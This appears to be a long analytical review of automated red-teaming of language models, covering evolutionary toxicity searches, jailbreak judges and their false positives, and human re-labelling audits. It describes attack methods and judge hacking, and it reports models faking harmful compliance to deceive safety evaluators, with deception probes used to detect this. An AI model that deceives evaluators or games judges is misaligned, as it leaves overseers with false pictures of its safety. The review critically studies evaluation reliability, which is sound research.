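An average of 4.5 on a five-point scale means that few of the responses could have been false positives. At least three quarters of the ratings must have been "very toxic" or "extremely toxic", since the average would be exactly 4.5 if a quarter of the ratings were 3 and the rest were 5. No more than four of the 30 responses could have averaged 1.5 or lower, even if everyone gave all the others the top rating. The researchers also chose the responses at random.

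This is good evidence that a search guided by a comment-moderation classifier can find real toxicity. In the curiosity-driven search against Llama 2, by contrast, the printed successes look like false positives.

Two features of EvoTox may have helped. Its search runs 50 tests, which gives it fewer chances to collect classifier errors than a search that tries tens of thousands of prompts. Its generator also aims at specific kinds of abuse from the start, so the score isn't the only thing guiding the search.

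A third possibility is that rephrasing keeps the prompts close to ordinary language. The researchers asked 81 people to compare the fluency of prompts in pairs, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, they rated EvoTox's prompts as more fluent than the jailbreak templates by 0.50 and AutoDAN's prompts by 0.13, but less fluent than the dataset's own questions by 0.14. The participants agreed only slightly with one another. The researchers didn't test whether any of these features explains the result.

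### What the ratings leave open

Both the score and perceived toxicity rose between the start and the end of the search. The paper doesn't report how scores and ratings were related among the evolved prompts, so we can't tell whether a response that scored 0.6 was usually perceived as more toxic than one that scored 0.4.

The ratings are also surprisingly high given the scores. In Corbo and colleagues' preliminary searches, scores levelled off at an average of 0.35, so two of the four versions of EvoTox halve any score above that to push the search away from prompts that already do well. Perspective's guidance suggests that researchers use a threshold of at least 0.7, and by that standard a typical search ended without finding anything toxic. Yet the raters found a random sample of the results very to extremely toxic.

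The paper doesn't give the scores of the 30 responses, which may have been higher than in the preliminary searches. Perspective may instead have underrated the responses, as it often does with implied abuse. The raters may also have judged something broader than rudeness, since the researchers chose them for their experience in mental health and many of the starting questions are requests for help with something harmful.

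If Perspective did underrate the responses, the search still worked because it only needs scores that rank them in roughly the right order. Scores that are far too low can guide a search well, but they are much less useful for deciding whether it has found toxic responses.

The comparison with the starting questions also favours the evolved prompts, because each evolved prompt was selected by comparing up to 50 responses and its starting question was not. Some of the increase could therefore come from having more attempts. The random-question baseline accounts for this by also having 50 attempts, but the raters saw none of its responses. The difference between 1.6 and 4.5 is probably too large for extra attempts alone to explain.

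Corbo and colleagues list several threats to the validity of their study. They tested no closed models, although they treated DeepSeek-V3 as one by using only its public interface. They consider 60 responses a small sample, but accepted it to limit the raters' work. All the raters were Western European, so the researchers don't generalise the result to other cultures. They don't list errors by Perspective as a threat.

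Such errors could also affect the researchers' conclusion that racism and homophobia are the models' most common weaknesses. They counted how often each of the five kinds of rephrasing won a round, which would be 20% of the time if all five worked equally well. The racist kind won up to about 32% of rounds, depending on the target, and the homophobic kind up to about 30%, while the generic kind won at most about 15%. But Perspective tends to raise scores when a text names certain groups, which could produce the same pattern, and the human study is too small to separate the two explanations.

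### ToxSearch and its elite prompts

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes a larger evolutionary search and cites EvoTox as a predecessor. Its population of prompts starts with 100 questions and grows over 50 generations. In each generation, the search picks two or three parent prompts and rewrites them in twelve ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym or merging two questions. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did the rewriting.

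Fitness is Perspective's score for a single attribute, Toxicity. This is the service's main attribute, and Perspective API lists it separately from the six that EvoTox combines. Two searches that both use Perspective can therefore maximise different scores.

A prompt counts as elite if its score is within 30% of the best score so far. This threshold is relative, so a search that finds nothing very toxic will still have elite prompts. If the best score is 0.40, a prompt needs only 0.28 to qualify.

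Ten runs produced 437 different elite prompts. Their scores on Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.279 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.342 and a standard deviation of 0.050. None reached 0.7. Given this mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most about 9% of the prompts scored above 0.5, the cut-off Lee and colleagues used.

ToxSearch's low scores don't prove that its responses were harmless. EvoTox's preliminary searches levelled off at about the same score, and its raters found real toxicity. But ToxSearch reports no human check. Judging by the scores alone, its elite responses could be as abusive as EvoTox's or no worse than tactless, so its description of "highly toxic outputs" is hard to justify on this evidence.

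The researchers then sent each of the 437 prompts once to six other models.

| Model | Mean score | Invalid responses (mostly refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source of the prompts) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that the prompts transfer to other models but lose a good deal of their effect, with scores 30% to 54% lower than on the source model. (Their conclusion also says that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The means don't support this, since Qwen and Mistral both scored higher than the two Llama 3.2 models.)

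### A score from a single response

A language model with a temperature above zero can give different answers to the same prompt, and those answers can get different scores. Shelar and Desell used a temperature of 0.7 and scored one response per prompt. EvoTox's budget of 50 tests also allows only one response to each new prompt. A prompt can therefore score highly because it reliably draws toxic responses or because it drew one by chance.

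The search selected the 437 prompts for their scores on Llama 3.1, not on the other six models. If the 0.342 is the average of the scores that got the prompts selected, some of the drop on the other models is regression to the mean, the tendency of anything chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one next time.

The paper describes no new toxicity test on the source model. It says the researchers kept the highest score when the same prompt appeared more than once among the elites. The numbers also look like selected scores. None of the 437 scores fell below 0.279, and their standard deviation was about half the 0.089 to 0.121 found on the other models. If Llama 3.1 had answered all the prompts again, some of the new responses would almost certainly have scored lower.

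An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 prompts are all equally effective, and that each draws a response scoring 0.35 one time in five and 0.15 the rest of the time. A search that tests each prompt once and keeps those that scored 0.35 will end up with about 200 elite prompts, which average 0.35. If the tester then runs the same 200 prompts on the same model again, they will average

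$$0.2 \times 0.35 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.19$$

The score has dropped by 46%, even though neither the prompts nor the model changed.

Real prompts differ, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Suppose instead that the average prompt scores 0.20 on Llama 3.1, and that half the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between prompts and half from chance. By the selection formula in the first section, the elite prompts would then keep half of their lead over the average in a new run on Llama 3.1, scoring about 0.271 instead of 0.342. Measured from 0.271, the drop is 11% for Qwen instead of the reported 30%, and 42% for Llama 3.2 3B instead of 54%.

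These estimates depend on two guesses, the average of 0.20 and the equal split, and the paper doesn't report the repeated responses needed to measure them. If chance accounted for three quarters of the variance, the new average on Llama 3.1 would be about 0.236. That is slightly below Qwen's 0.240, so the apparent drop on Qwen would disappear.

The comparison among the six other models doesn't have this problem, because the search selected for a high score on none of them.

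**Refusals on the source model.** According to the first row of the paper's table, 25 of the 437 prompts drew an invalid response from Llama 3.1, even though all 437 had earned elite scores on that model. If this figure describes the saved responses, the search rewarded 25 responses that the researchers' own check classed as invalid, probably because the classifier made errors. If it comes from a new run, 25 prompts that had once earned an elite score got a refusal or something similar the next time, so their elite scores depended partly on luck.

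Regression to the mean also affects the paper's results for its twelve ways of rewriting prompts. For all twelve, the new prompts scored lower on average than their parents. Many of the parents had been selected because of one high score, so even an exact copy would probably have scored lower. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that rewriting makes prompts worse.

The effect should be largest for informed evolution, which shows the generator the ten highest-scoring prompts. Shelar and Desell compare each new prompt's score with the highest of those ten, whereas for most of the other methods they compare it with the score of the prompt's own parent. The average change was −0.18 for informed evolution, which they describe as the steepest drop, and between −0.06 and −0.08 for the rest. But about 15% of informed evolution's valid new prompts became elite, compared with 4% to 9% for the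 other methods, so the steep drop may come mostly from the choice of comparison.

A tester can avoid most of the problem by running the prompts again and reporting only the new scores. Rerunning the 437 prompts on Llama 3.1 would have added 437 responses to the 2,622 used to test the six other models, an increase of one sixth.

### From toxicity to OpenAI's "illicit" score

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replaced Perspective with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and used its "illicit" score, which is meant to detect advice or instructions on wrongdoing. This search therefore targets a different kind of harm from the earlier one, and a response can score high without any rude words.

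The paper mainly tests whether a search finds a wider range of prompts if it groups similar ones into "species" and uses those groups to choose parents. The researchers compared four ways of doing this with a search without groups. They ran each version ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run.

The 50 highest-scoring prompts had a median score of 0.80 in the two best versions and 0.60 in the version without groups. The confidence intervals for the differences between the grouping methods included zero, so the researchers don't claim a reliable ranking of the methods. In every version, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

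The loss of variety makes the oracle's errors more damaging. In one version, 70 prompts that belonged to no species scored above 0.9, and 34 of them descended from the same starting question, about an attack on databases. If the classifier misjudges the target's usual answer to that question, nearly half of these top results are wrong.

Unlike ToxSearch, the new search tries to recognise refusals and penalise them. It multiplies a response's score by 0.85 if the response has one to four sentences, ends in a full stop or question mark, and matches one of 78 set phrases.

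This penalty helps most at the top of the scale. A refusal that the search detects can't score above 0.85, so it can't appear among the results above 0.9. The penalty is weak lower down, where a refusal with an original score of 0.60 still gets 0.51 and ranks above a compliant answer that scored 0.50. A five-sentence refusal gets no penalty, and long refusals that discuss the request are the kind a moderation classifier seems most likely to flag.

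A harsher penalty, such as multiplying the score by zero, would discard some real successes, because answers that contain a stock refusal phrase sometimes go on to comply. A partial penalty is a reasonable compromise when the refusal detector is crude, but it doesn't ensure that the search rewards compliance.

**The model behind the name can change.** The researchers called the service through the name "omni-moderation-latest". They note that OpenAI can change the model behind this name, and they treat the scores as fixed for the period of their experiments. That period may have been long, since the 40 runs with species took around 20 hours each on one graphics processor, which adds up to about a month on a single machine.

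A change in the middle of that month could look like a difference between search methods if one method ran mostly before the change and another mostly after it. Alternating the methods would reduce this risk, as would scoring the same few hundred texts at the start and end of the month, which would reveal most changes.

For future work, Shelar and Desell call for a moderation oracle with a fixed version, several responses per prompt and independent judgements of safety. They also want to test more target models. The first three changes would address the main weaknesses of both their papers as evidence about harm. The median of 0.80 shows that the search raised OpenAI's score, but nobody has reported whether the responses would help anyone do something illegal.

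### When the service changes

Perspective has a longer record of unannounced changes. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by rescoring old text with the service. Since the text was the same, any difference in the scores came from the service.

They began with RealToxicityPrompts, which was originally scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that Perspective scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%.) Only 232 prompts had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of complete sentences in the top quarter of the scoring range had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228, and the bottom quarter now held 48,600.

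They then rescored the saved outputs of the 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that was less than six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that score as toxic, 13 models got new values and 24 changed rank. A model can change rank without a new value if others move past it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic.

The changes also affected research on making models less toxic. For one method, published only months earlier, the average highest toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The researchers found no announcement that would explain such a large difference. Jigsaw has a mailing list for updates but has said it can't announce all of them.

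Between 2020 and 2023, the scores for threats and severe toxicity changed the most of the six attributes that EvoTox combines, roughly twice as much as the main Toxicity score. EvoTox takes the highest of its six scores, so a change to any one of them can change which prompt ranks first. ToxSearch uses only one attribute, which makes it less exposed to this problem. These measurements predate both searches, though, and don't show whether Perspective changed while either was running.

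An update during a search would affect which prompts the search selects, as well as the final scores. Suppose the best prompt in ToxSearch scores 0.50, so a prompt needs 0.35 to become elite. Jigsaw then updates the model, which lowers all new scores by a quarter. A new prompt that would have scored 0.44 now scores 0.33 and doesn't qualify, while an older, weaker prompt keeps its score of 0.36 and stays elite. The search would keep reusing old prompts, and the tester might conclude that it could no longer find better ones.

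A tester can't fully correct for a change in the classifier after a search. A benchmark's prompts don't depend on the scores, so anyone who has the saved responses can rescore them all. In a search, the scores determine which prompts the generator writes next. Rescoring the results shows whether the new version of the classifier still flags them, but not what the search would have found with that version from the start.

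Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers release their models' outputs along with the scores and the scoring date. Anyone comparing a new method with an older one should rescore the older outputs. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a control set of texts with each addition. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model.

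### After Perspective closes

The advice to rescore works only while the service exists, and Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that it will not help users move to another service and that it stopped handling new access requests in February 2026. Researchers who had no access by then already cannot repeat EvoTox or ToxSearch as published.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes the problem of silent retraining permanent. Nobody will be able to recover or verify a Perspective score, so benchmarks that depend on the service can no longer be reproduced. Biases in the scores will also stay unexplained, because Jigsaw has not published enough about the people who labelled the training data or the instructions they received. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before they are lost.

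To preserve what they can, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Developers of a new classifier can compare its scores with this fixed set.

The archive is of limited use for a search, however, because the search generates text that isn't in it. Someone could train a substitute for Perspective on the archived texts and scores, but even if it matched Perspective closely on those texts, it might make different errors on others, and the search would select for those errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, and their experiments show how quickly the gap between a substitute and the original can grow under optimisation.

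EvoTox's code and data are public, so other researchers can rerun the search with a different oracle after the closure. That would test the search method but would not reproduce the published result. If the new search found less toxicity, the cause could be the change of oracle, a newer target model or chance.

Shelar and Desell moved to OpenAI's endpoint, but Hartmann and colleagues note that such a move recreates the same dependence on a commercial service. They recommend open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers, because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. When a language model is used as a judge, they recommend publishing its settings and full instructions. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible.

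Using a fixed version of a classifier makes its scores repeatable but doesn't make them correct. If a frozen classifier scores a refusal wrongly, it will give that refusal the same wrong score every time, and someone with a public copy can search for such errors with no limit on queries. Still, other researchers can find and measure an error that repeats.

Even after Perspective has closed, people can also rate the responses that a search saved. Human ratings of the responses to ToxSearch's 437 elite prompts would show how toxic those responses were.

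## Answers that sound harmful but give no harmful help

People can usually tell whether a response is rude, but it is much harder to tell whether a set of instructions would work. This matters for any search that rewards advice on wrongdoing, such as Shelar and Desell's search with OpenAI's "illicit" score. Some false positives in such a search occur because the target model appears to comply but gives an answer that is empty, wrong or invented.

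### Empty jailbreaks

Papers on jailbreaks often claim success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak whose paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the opening of a dangerous-looking answer. The full answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They attribute the high reported rates to the scoring, because many evaluators count every response that isn't an explicit refusal as a success.

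Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden prompts and a rubric for a language-model judge. They chose prompts whose answers a person with internet access could write within an hour, so that the answers are easy to check. The judge first writes out its reasoning, then decides whether the response refused (0 or 1) and grades how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

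$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal always scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest grade for both specificity and convincingness. An answer graded 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, the average of 0.25 and 0.5.

Under the instructions that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge must also pick the higher grade when in doubt. That makes sense if missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, but it gives a search extra reward for answers of doubtful quality.

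To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses for how far the model had been jailbroken, and used the median rating for each response. The responses came from 17 jailbreaks and four models, one of which (Dolphin) had no safety training left. The table compares six evaluators with these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each evaluator ranked the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

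| Evaluator | Average bias | Average error | Average error where people rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
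| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

These errors imply that people rated about three quarters of the responses completely harmless. The search for refusal phrases gave those responses an average score of about 0.65, while the StrongREJECT rubric gave them an average of 0.039.

OpenAI's endpoint had the opposite problem. It flagged hardly any of the responses that people found harmful, although it gave the harmless ones an average score of only 0.019.

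The negative correlation for refusal phrases is based on only 17 jailbreaks, so it could be due to chance. Even so, a search that rewards non-refusal would not have reliably found the better jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's lead over the HarmBench classifier is small. StrongREJECT's prompts were also designed to be easy to check, so it may be less accurate on specialised subjects.

### Attacks that spoil the answer

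Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks which defeat refusal also make the model less capable. They tested this in two ways with 37 jailbreaks:

- They applied each jailbreak to the forbidden prompts and gave the results to Dolphin. Dolphin answers such prompts anyway, so any difference in score should come from the quality of its answers.
- They applied each jailbreak to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o.

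In both tests, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. This may be partly because refusals were counted by searching for set phrases. A jailbreak that makes a model incoherent will produce few of those phrases, and its answers will also be poor.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) have stronger evidence because they could check the answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, for instance in maths and biology, then applied eight jailbreaks. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy dropped by up to 92%, depending on the jailbreak.

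Some of the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested did produce answers useful to an attacker. If an attacker uses the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each prompt, the average score is between 0.95 and 0.99 on three safety-trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models remained highly vulnerable.

This figure is the highest of 37 scores, though, so the evaluator's errors can inflate it. Suppose the average of 0.039 for harmless responses means that the evaluator gives 3.9% of them a full score at random. The chance of at least one full score among 37 harmless responses is then 77% ($1 - 0.961^{37}$). The real chance is probably lower, since errors tend to recur and many false scores will be partial. The best single jailbreak also averaged 0.72 to 0.74 across all the prompts, which errors of this size can't explain.

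### Successes that experts rejected

*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of answer that evaluators mistake for successful jailbreaks. Some argue against the request, for example by condemning hatred when the prompt asked for it. Others drift to an unrelated subject, get the facts wrong or make no sense. Mei and colleagues call all four hallucinations, though the word usually means false statements by a language model.

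The BabyBLUE evaluator starts with the HarmBench classifier and applies further checks to the answers that the classifier flags. The checks depend on the request. BabyBLUE runs code in an isolated environment, compares technical answers with reference answers written by experts, and scores harassment with Detoxify.

Human experts then reviewed 200 responses and found 90 of them harmful.

| Evaluator | Responses flagged | Confirmed by experts | Precision | Harmful responses missed |
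|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (refusal phrases) | 95 | 40 | 42% | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 70 | 64% | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 86% | 22 |

More than a third of the outputs that the HarmBench classifier labeled as successful attacks were false positives. BabyBLUE's extra checks removed 29 of these 40 false positives and only two real successes.

These proportions probably don't hold for ordinary red teaming. Half the responses came from a dataset that Mei and colleagues built to include cases where hallucinations are hard to detect, and the evaluator that did best was the one they designed for such cases.

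The results for individual models also suggest that attacks make answers less useful. On the new dataset, the HarmBench classifier gave seven automated attacks an average success rate of 54% on Vicuna 7B, an open model, while BabyBLUE gave them 25%. For direct requests with no attack, the two evaluators' rates were close, at 12% and 10%. The pattern was similar on a Mistral model, where the rates were 52% and 28% for the attacks and both were 15% for direct requests.

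### Malicious wording without the facts

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what judges respond to by changing the facts in answers while keeping their tone. They wrote 50 questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the facts with invented ones, leaving the malicious-sounding opening and ending in place.

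Four language models judged the results, each with five published judge prompts. When every fact was false, 13 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt still rated at least 82% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. With the prompt from the benchmark JailbreakBench, every model did so for 98% to 100% of the answers. Replacing only some of the facts with false ones barely lowered the rates.

The lowest rate was 0%, for Qwen2.5-32B with one of the prompts, while GPT-4o reached 60% with the same prompt. This doesn't prove that Qwen checked the facts, since it may have flagged very little. Verdicts differed between prompts even when all the facts were real.

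Most of these judges probably couldn't have checked the facts even if their prompts had asked them to. The four models answered 62% to 67% of true-or-false questions about the same kinds of crime correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yan and colleagues conclude that attacks guided by such judges will optimise for malicious-sounding language instead of usable content. They see some good in this, since the feedback won't help a criminal improve a plan. But it also means that a tester's search can keep raising the score without finding more dangerous answers.

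Better general instructions may not be enough. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that evaluators lacked criteria specific to each question. Without such criteria, a judge has to supply the correct answer from its own knowledge.

### Deliberately flawed answers

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately flawed. In one example, QwQ-32B describes how to make chemicals that don't exist.

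More than 80 models received clearly harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a fake answer. The instructions gave arguments and an example for each option.

Many models often faked harmful help. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more often. Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 faked far more often than Grok 3, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Qwen3-32B faked 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 5% when it didn't. How often a model faked was not reliably related to its general capability or to how likely it was to lie in another benchmark.

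These rates come from models that had just read an argument for faking, so they may be higher than in an ordinary test. But faking also occurs spontaneously. Panfilov and colleagues cite red-team studies by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model appeared to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which caused errors in automated evaluation.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed every model to fake harmful answers, removed the refusals and scored the remaining answers with eight judges. The table shows the average scores for three of the models, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful.

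| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original version) | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| HarmScore | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.836 |
| JailJudge | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.967 | 0.894 | 0.945 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-5 mini | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| WildGuard | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.991 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| JailbreakBench with GPT-5 mini | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

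More capable models generally produced fakes that scored higher. Llama Guard did best of the eight classifiers, but the researchers attribute this to how little it flags, which also makes it miss a lot of real harm.

StrongREJECT and HarmScore are meant to distinguish useful answers from mere compliance, but both failed on answers that sounded harmful and gave no harmful help. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, and a good fake can be specific and convincing too. Its rubric therefore works well against empty answers but poorly against detailed wrong ones.

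Some high scores may have been right, because a model can ignore the instruction to fake an answer and give a correct one. Panfilov and colleagues examined the models' internals to estimate how often the answers were deceptive.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers trained probes on true facts that a model presented either honestly or dishonestly. They then tested the probes on maths problems with a harmful theme and verifiable answers. They counted an answer as deceptive if a model told to deceive got the problem wrong but could solve a harmless version of it.

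The probes identified these answers well in larger models, with F1 scores of 96% for QwQ-32B, 80% for Nemotron-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B. In the two smallest Qwen3 models, the scores were below 15%.

The probes flagged at least 99.6% of the three larger models' fake answers to harmful requests, and 0.5% to 4.8% of responses to ordinary harmless requests. This comparison alone would be weak evidence, since the probes might have reacted to the harmful subject. The maths test is more convincing because all its problems had a harmful theme.

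Another check was to add the probe's learned direction to QwQ-32B's activations, or subtract it from them. The share of deceptive maths answers then ranged from 5% to 96%, so the direction affects the model's behaviour.

Probes need access to a model's internals, which outside testers don't have for closed models. GPT-5 did about as well as the probes on the maths test by reading the models' written reasoning along with their answers. But both methods depend on that reasoning. The probes stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-32B whose written reasoning didn't reflect its deception.

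Even a perfect deception probe would miss some useless answers. It should flag deliberate fakes but not honest mistakes, which involve no deception. Most of the wrong answers that Mei and colleagues describe could therefore pass.

The researchers also ran an automated attack on Qwen3-32B with 50 harmful requests, after instructing the model to fake harmful answers. The model stopped refusing as the attack continued, and the HarmBench classifier scored its answers as harmful. The probe classified 96% of those answers as deceptive. When the model had ordinary safety instructions instead, the probe classified its compliant answers as honest.

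A second output-based judge would have been little protection here, since all eight judges scored good fakes highly. Repeating the prompt wouldn't help either, because a model told to fake will probably do so again.

A developer might welcome fake harmful answers as a defence, because an attacker can't tell them from real ones. Panfilov and colleagues advise against training a model to give them, because the dishonesty could spread to other subjects and the developer could become overconfident about the model's safety.

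### Three meanings of harm

Whether all these answers are false positives depends on what the tester means by harm. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot never to reveal the recipe for its ginger biscuits. A tester asks anyway, and the chatbot politely provides exact quantities, an oven temperature and a baking time. But the chatbot has invented the recipe, and following it produces biscuits too hard to eat.

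| Meaning of harm | Verdict on the recipe | Oracles that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to comply | Harmful, because the chatbot gave a recipe instead of refusing | Searches for refusal phrases, guard models, the HarmBench classifier |
| Usable help | Harmless, because nobody could bake the biscuits from it | BabyBLUE's reference answers and code tests; StrongREJECT and HarmScore, if convincing answers are also correct |
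| Offensive language | Harmless, and a correct recipe would get the same verdict | Perspective, Detoxify, hate-speech classifiers |

A StrongREJECT judge that can't distinguish an invented recipe from a real one could give the invented recipe top grades for specificity and convincingness, resulting in a score of 1. In practice, the rubric measures how useful an answer looks to the judge.

Some oracles mix the definitions. The harassment scores from OpenAI's endpoint measure offensive language, while its "illicit" score is closer to measuring compliance. BabyBLUE checks whether technical answers are correct but uses a toxicity score for harassment, which is reasonable because an insult can hurt without being accurate. The HarmBench classifier distinguished empty answers from detailed ones fairly well in Souly and colleagues' test, but it does not distinguish correct answers from detailed fakes.

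The case for counting compliance, even when the answer is wrong, is that safety training is supposed to produce refusals, and a wrong answer can show that the training failed. A more capable model might answer the same prompt correctly. Labellers also don't need expert knowledge to judge compliance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that used StrongREJECT to select responses for labelling, labellers judged the model's intent and compliance and disregarded technical accuracy.

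Deliberate fakes are hard to classify under this definition. They look like compliance, but the model has withheld the help, so its safety training arguably worked. Someone who reads only the answer will usually count a fake as a failure of the safeguards, but a reliable probe could let them count it as a disguised refusal.

Mei and colleagues argue for judging answers by their usefulness, so that safety work concentrates on those that could cause real damage. This standard is closer to what most people fear from a jailbreak, but it takes a lot of work to apply and can miss some harms. Wrong instructions can injure the person who follows them, and a partly correct answer may be enough for someone who already knows the rest.

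For abusive language, usefulness is beside the point. EvoTox's raters didn't need to check whether the insults were true.

Precision changes with the definition too. If a search collects 100 polite, detailed and entirely wrong answers, its precision is 100% under the compliance definition and 0% under the other two. A tester who measures success with a guard model and then claims that the target gives criminals usable help has changed definitions.

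## Human re-labelling of attacks that judges called successful

Mei and colleagues had experts check 200 responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a similar but much larger audit from March 2026, researchers attacked four language models, collected responses that an automated judge had flagged as successful jailbreaks, and had people label 6,642 of them. They conclude that judges are often no better than chance on such responses, and that judge errors inflate the reported success of many attacks.

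The claim about attacks is fairly well supported. The claim about chance holds for an unusual selection of responses, but other 2026 audits that sampled differently found much higher accuracy.

### How the audit worked

The researchers tested 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B. They used five attack methods, which differ in how much they rely on a judge. Standard GCG, for example, optimises a prompt without a judge. Best-of-N samples many responses and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's score as its reward.

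People rated each response for harm on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "harmful" or "harmless" for most of the analysis. A review of 90 items found 95% agreement with the labels, which is high for this kind of task. In another 2026 audit, described below, two people independently labelled 1,200 responses and disagreed about 227 of them (19%), though they were choosing among four categories.

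The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge. All the results depend partly on their decisions to label only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged and to balance the classes before measuring accuracy. Balancing made half the responses harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Implicit and explicit judge hacking

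The paper distinguishes two ways an attack can benefit from a judge's errors. In explicit judge hacking, the optimisation loop uses the judge's verdict, as in GCG-REINFORCE and the reinforcement-learning searches described earlier. In implicit judge hacking, the attack gets no feedback from the judge but produces many responses, and a single false positive among them is enough for the attack to count as a success.

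Implicit hacking gets worse with more samples, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. Suppose a target complies with half of the behaviours one time in five and always refuses the other half. Suppose also that the judge flags every harmful response and 1% of harmless ones.

With one sample per behaviour, the judge counts about 11% of behaviours as broken, and 92% of the flagged responses are harmful. When sampling continues until the first flag, up to 100 samples per behaviour, the judge counts 82% of behaviours as broken, but only 59% of the flagged responses are harmful. The attack soon succeeds on nearly every behaviour that the target will comply with. After that, extra samples mostly add false positives on behaviours that the target always refuses.

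### What the labels showed

The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to direct requests, with no attack, was as low as 45% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and as high as 58% when Gemma 3 27B did. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends on the combination of attack and target.

Some of this difference may be due to chance. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, so a balanced set can contain at most 2,874 responses, or about 140 for each pairing of five attacks with four targets. With samples of that size, chance typically shifts accuracy by about 4 points.

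Changing a judge's threshold wouldn't fix the problem. JailJudge's ROC AUC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for standard GCG, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge in its loop, so its lower score is what we would expect from explicit judge hacking, but results from one judge on one target are only weak evidence of that.

The researchers also tracked several attacks during optimisation. Human-rated harm stayed roughly level, and neither the judges' scores nor their accuracy rose consistently. The researchers suggest that current attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge that have little to do with harm.

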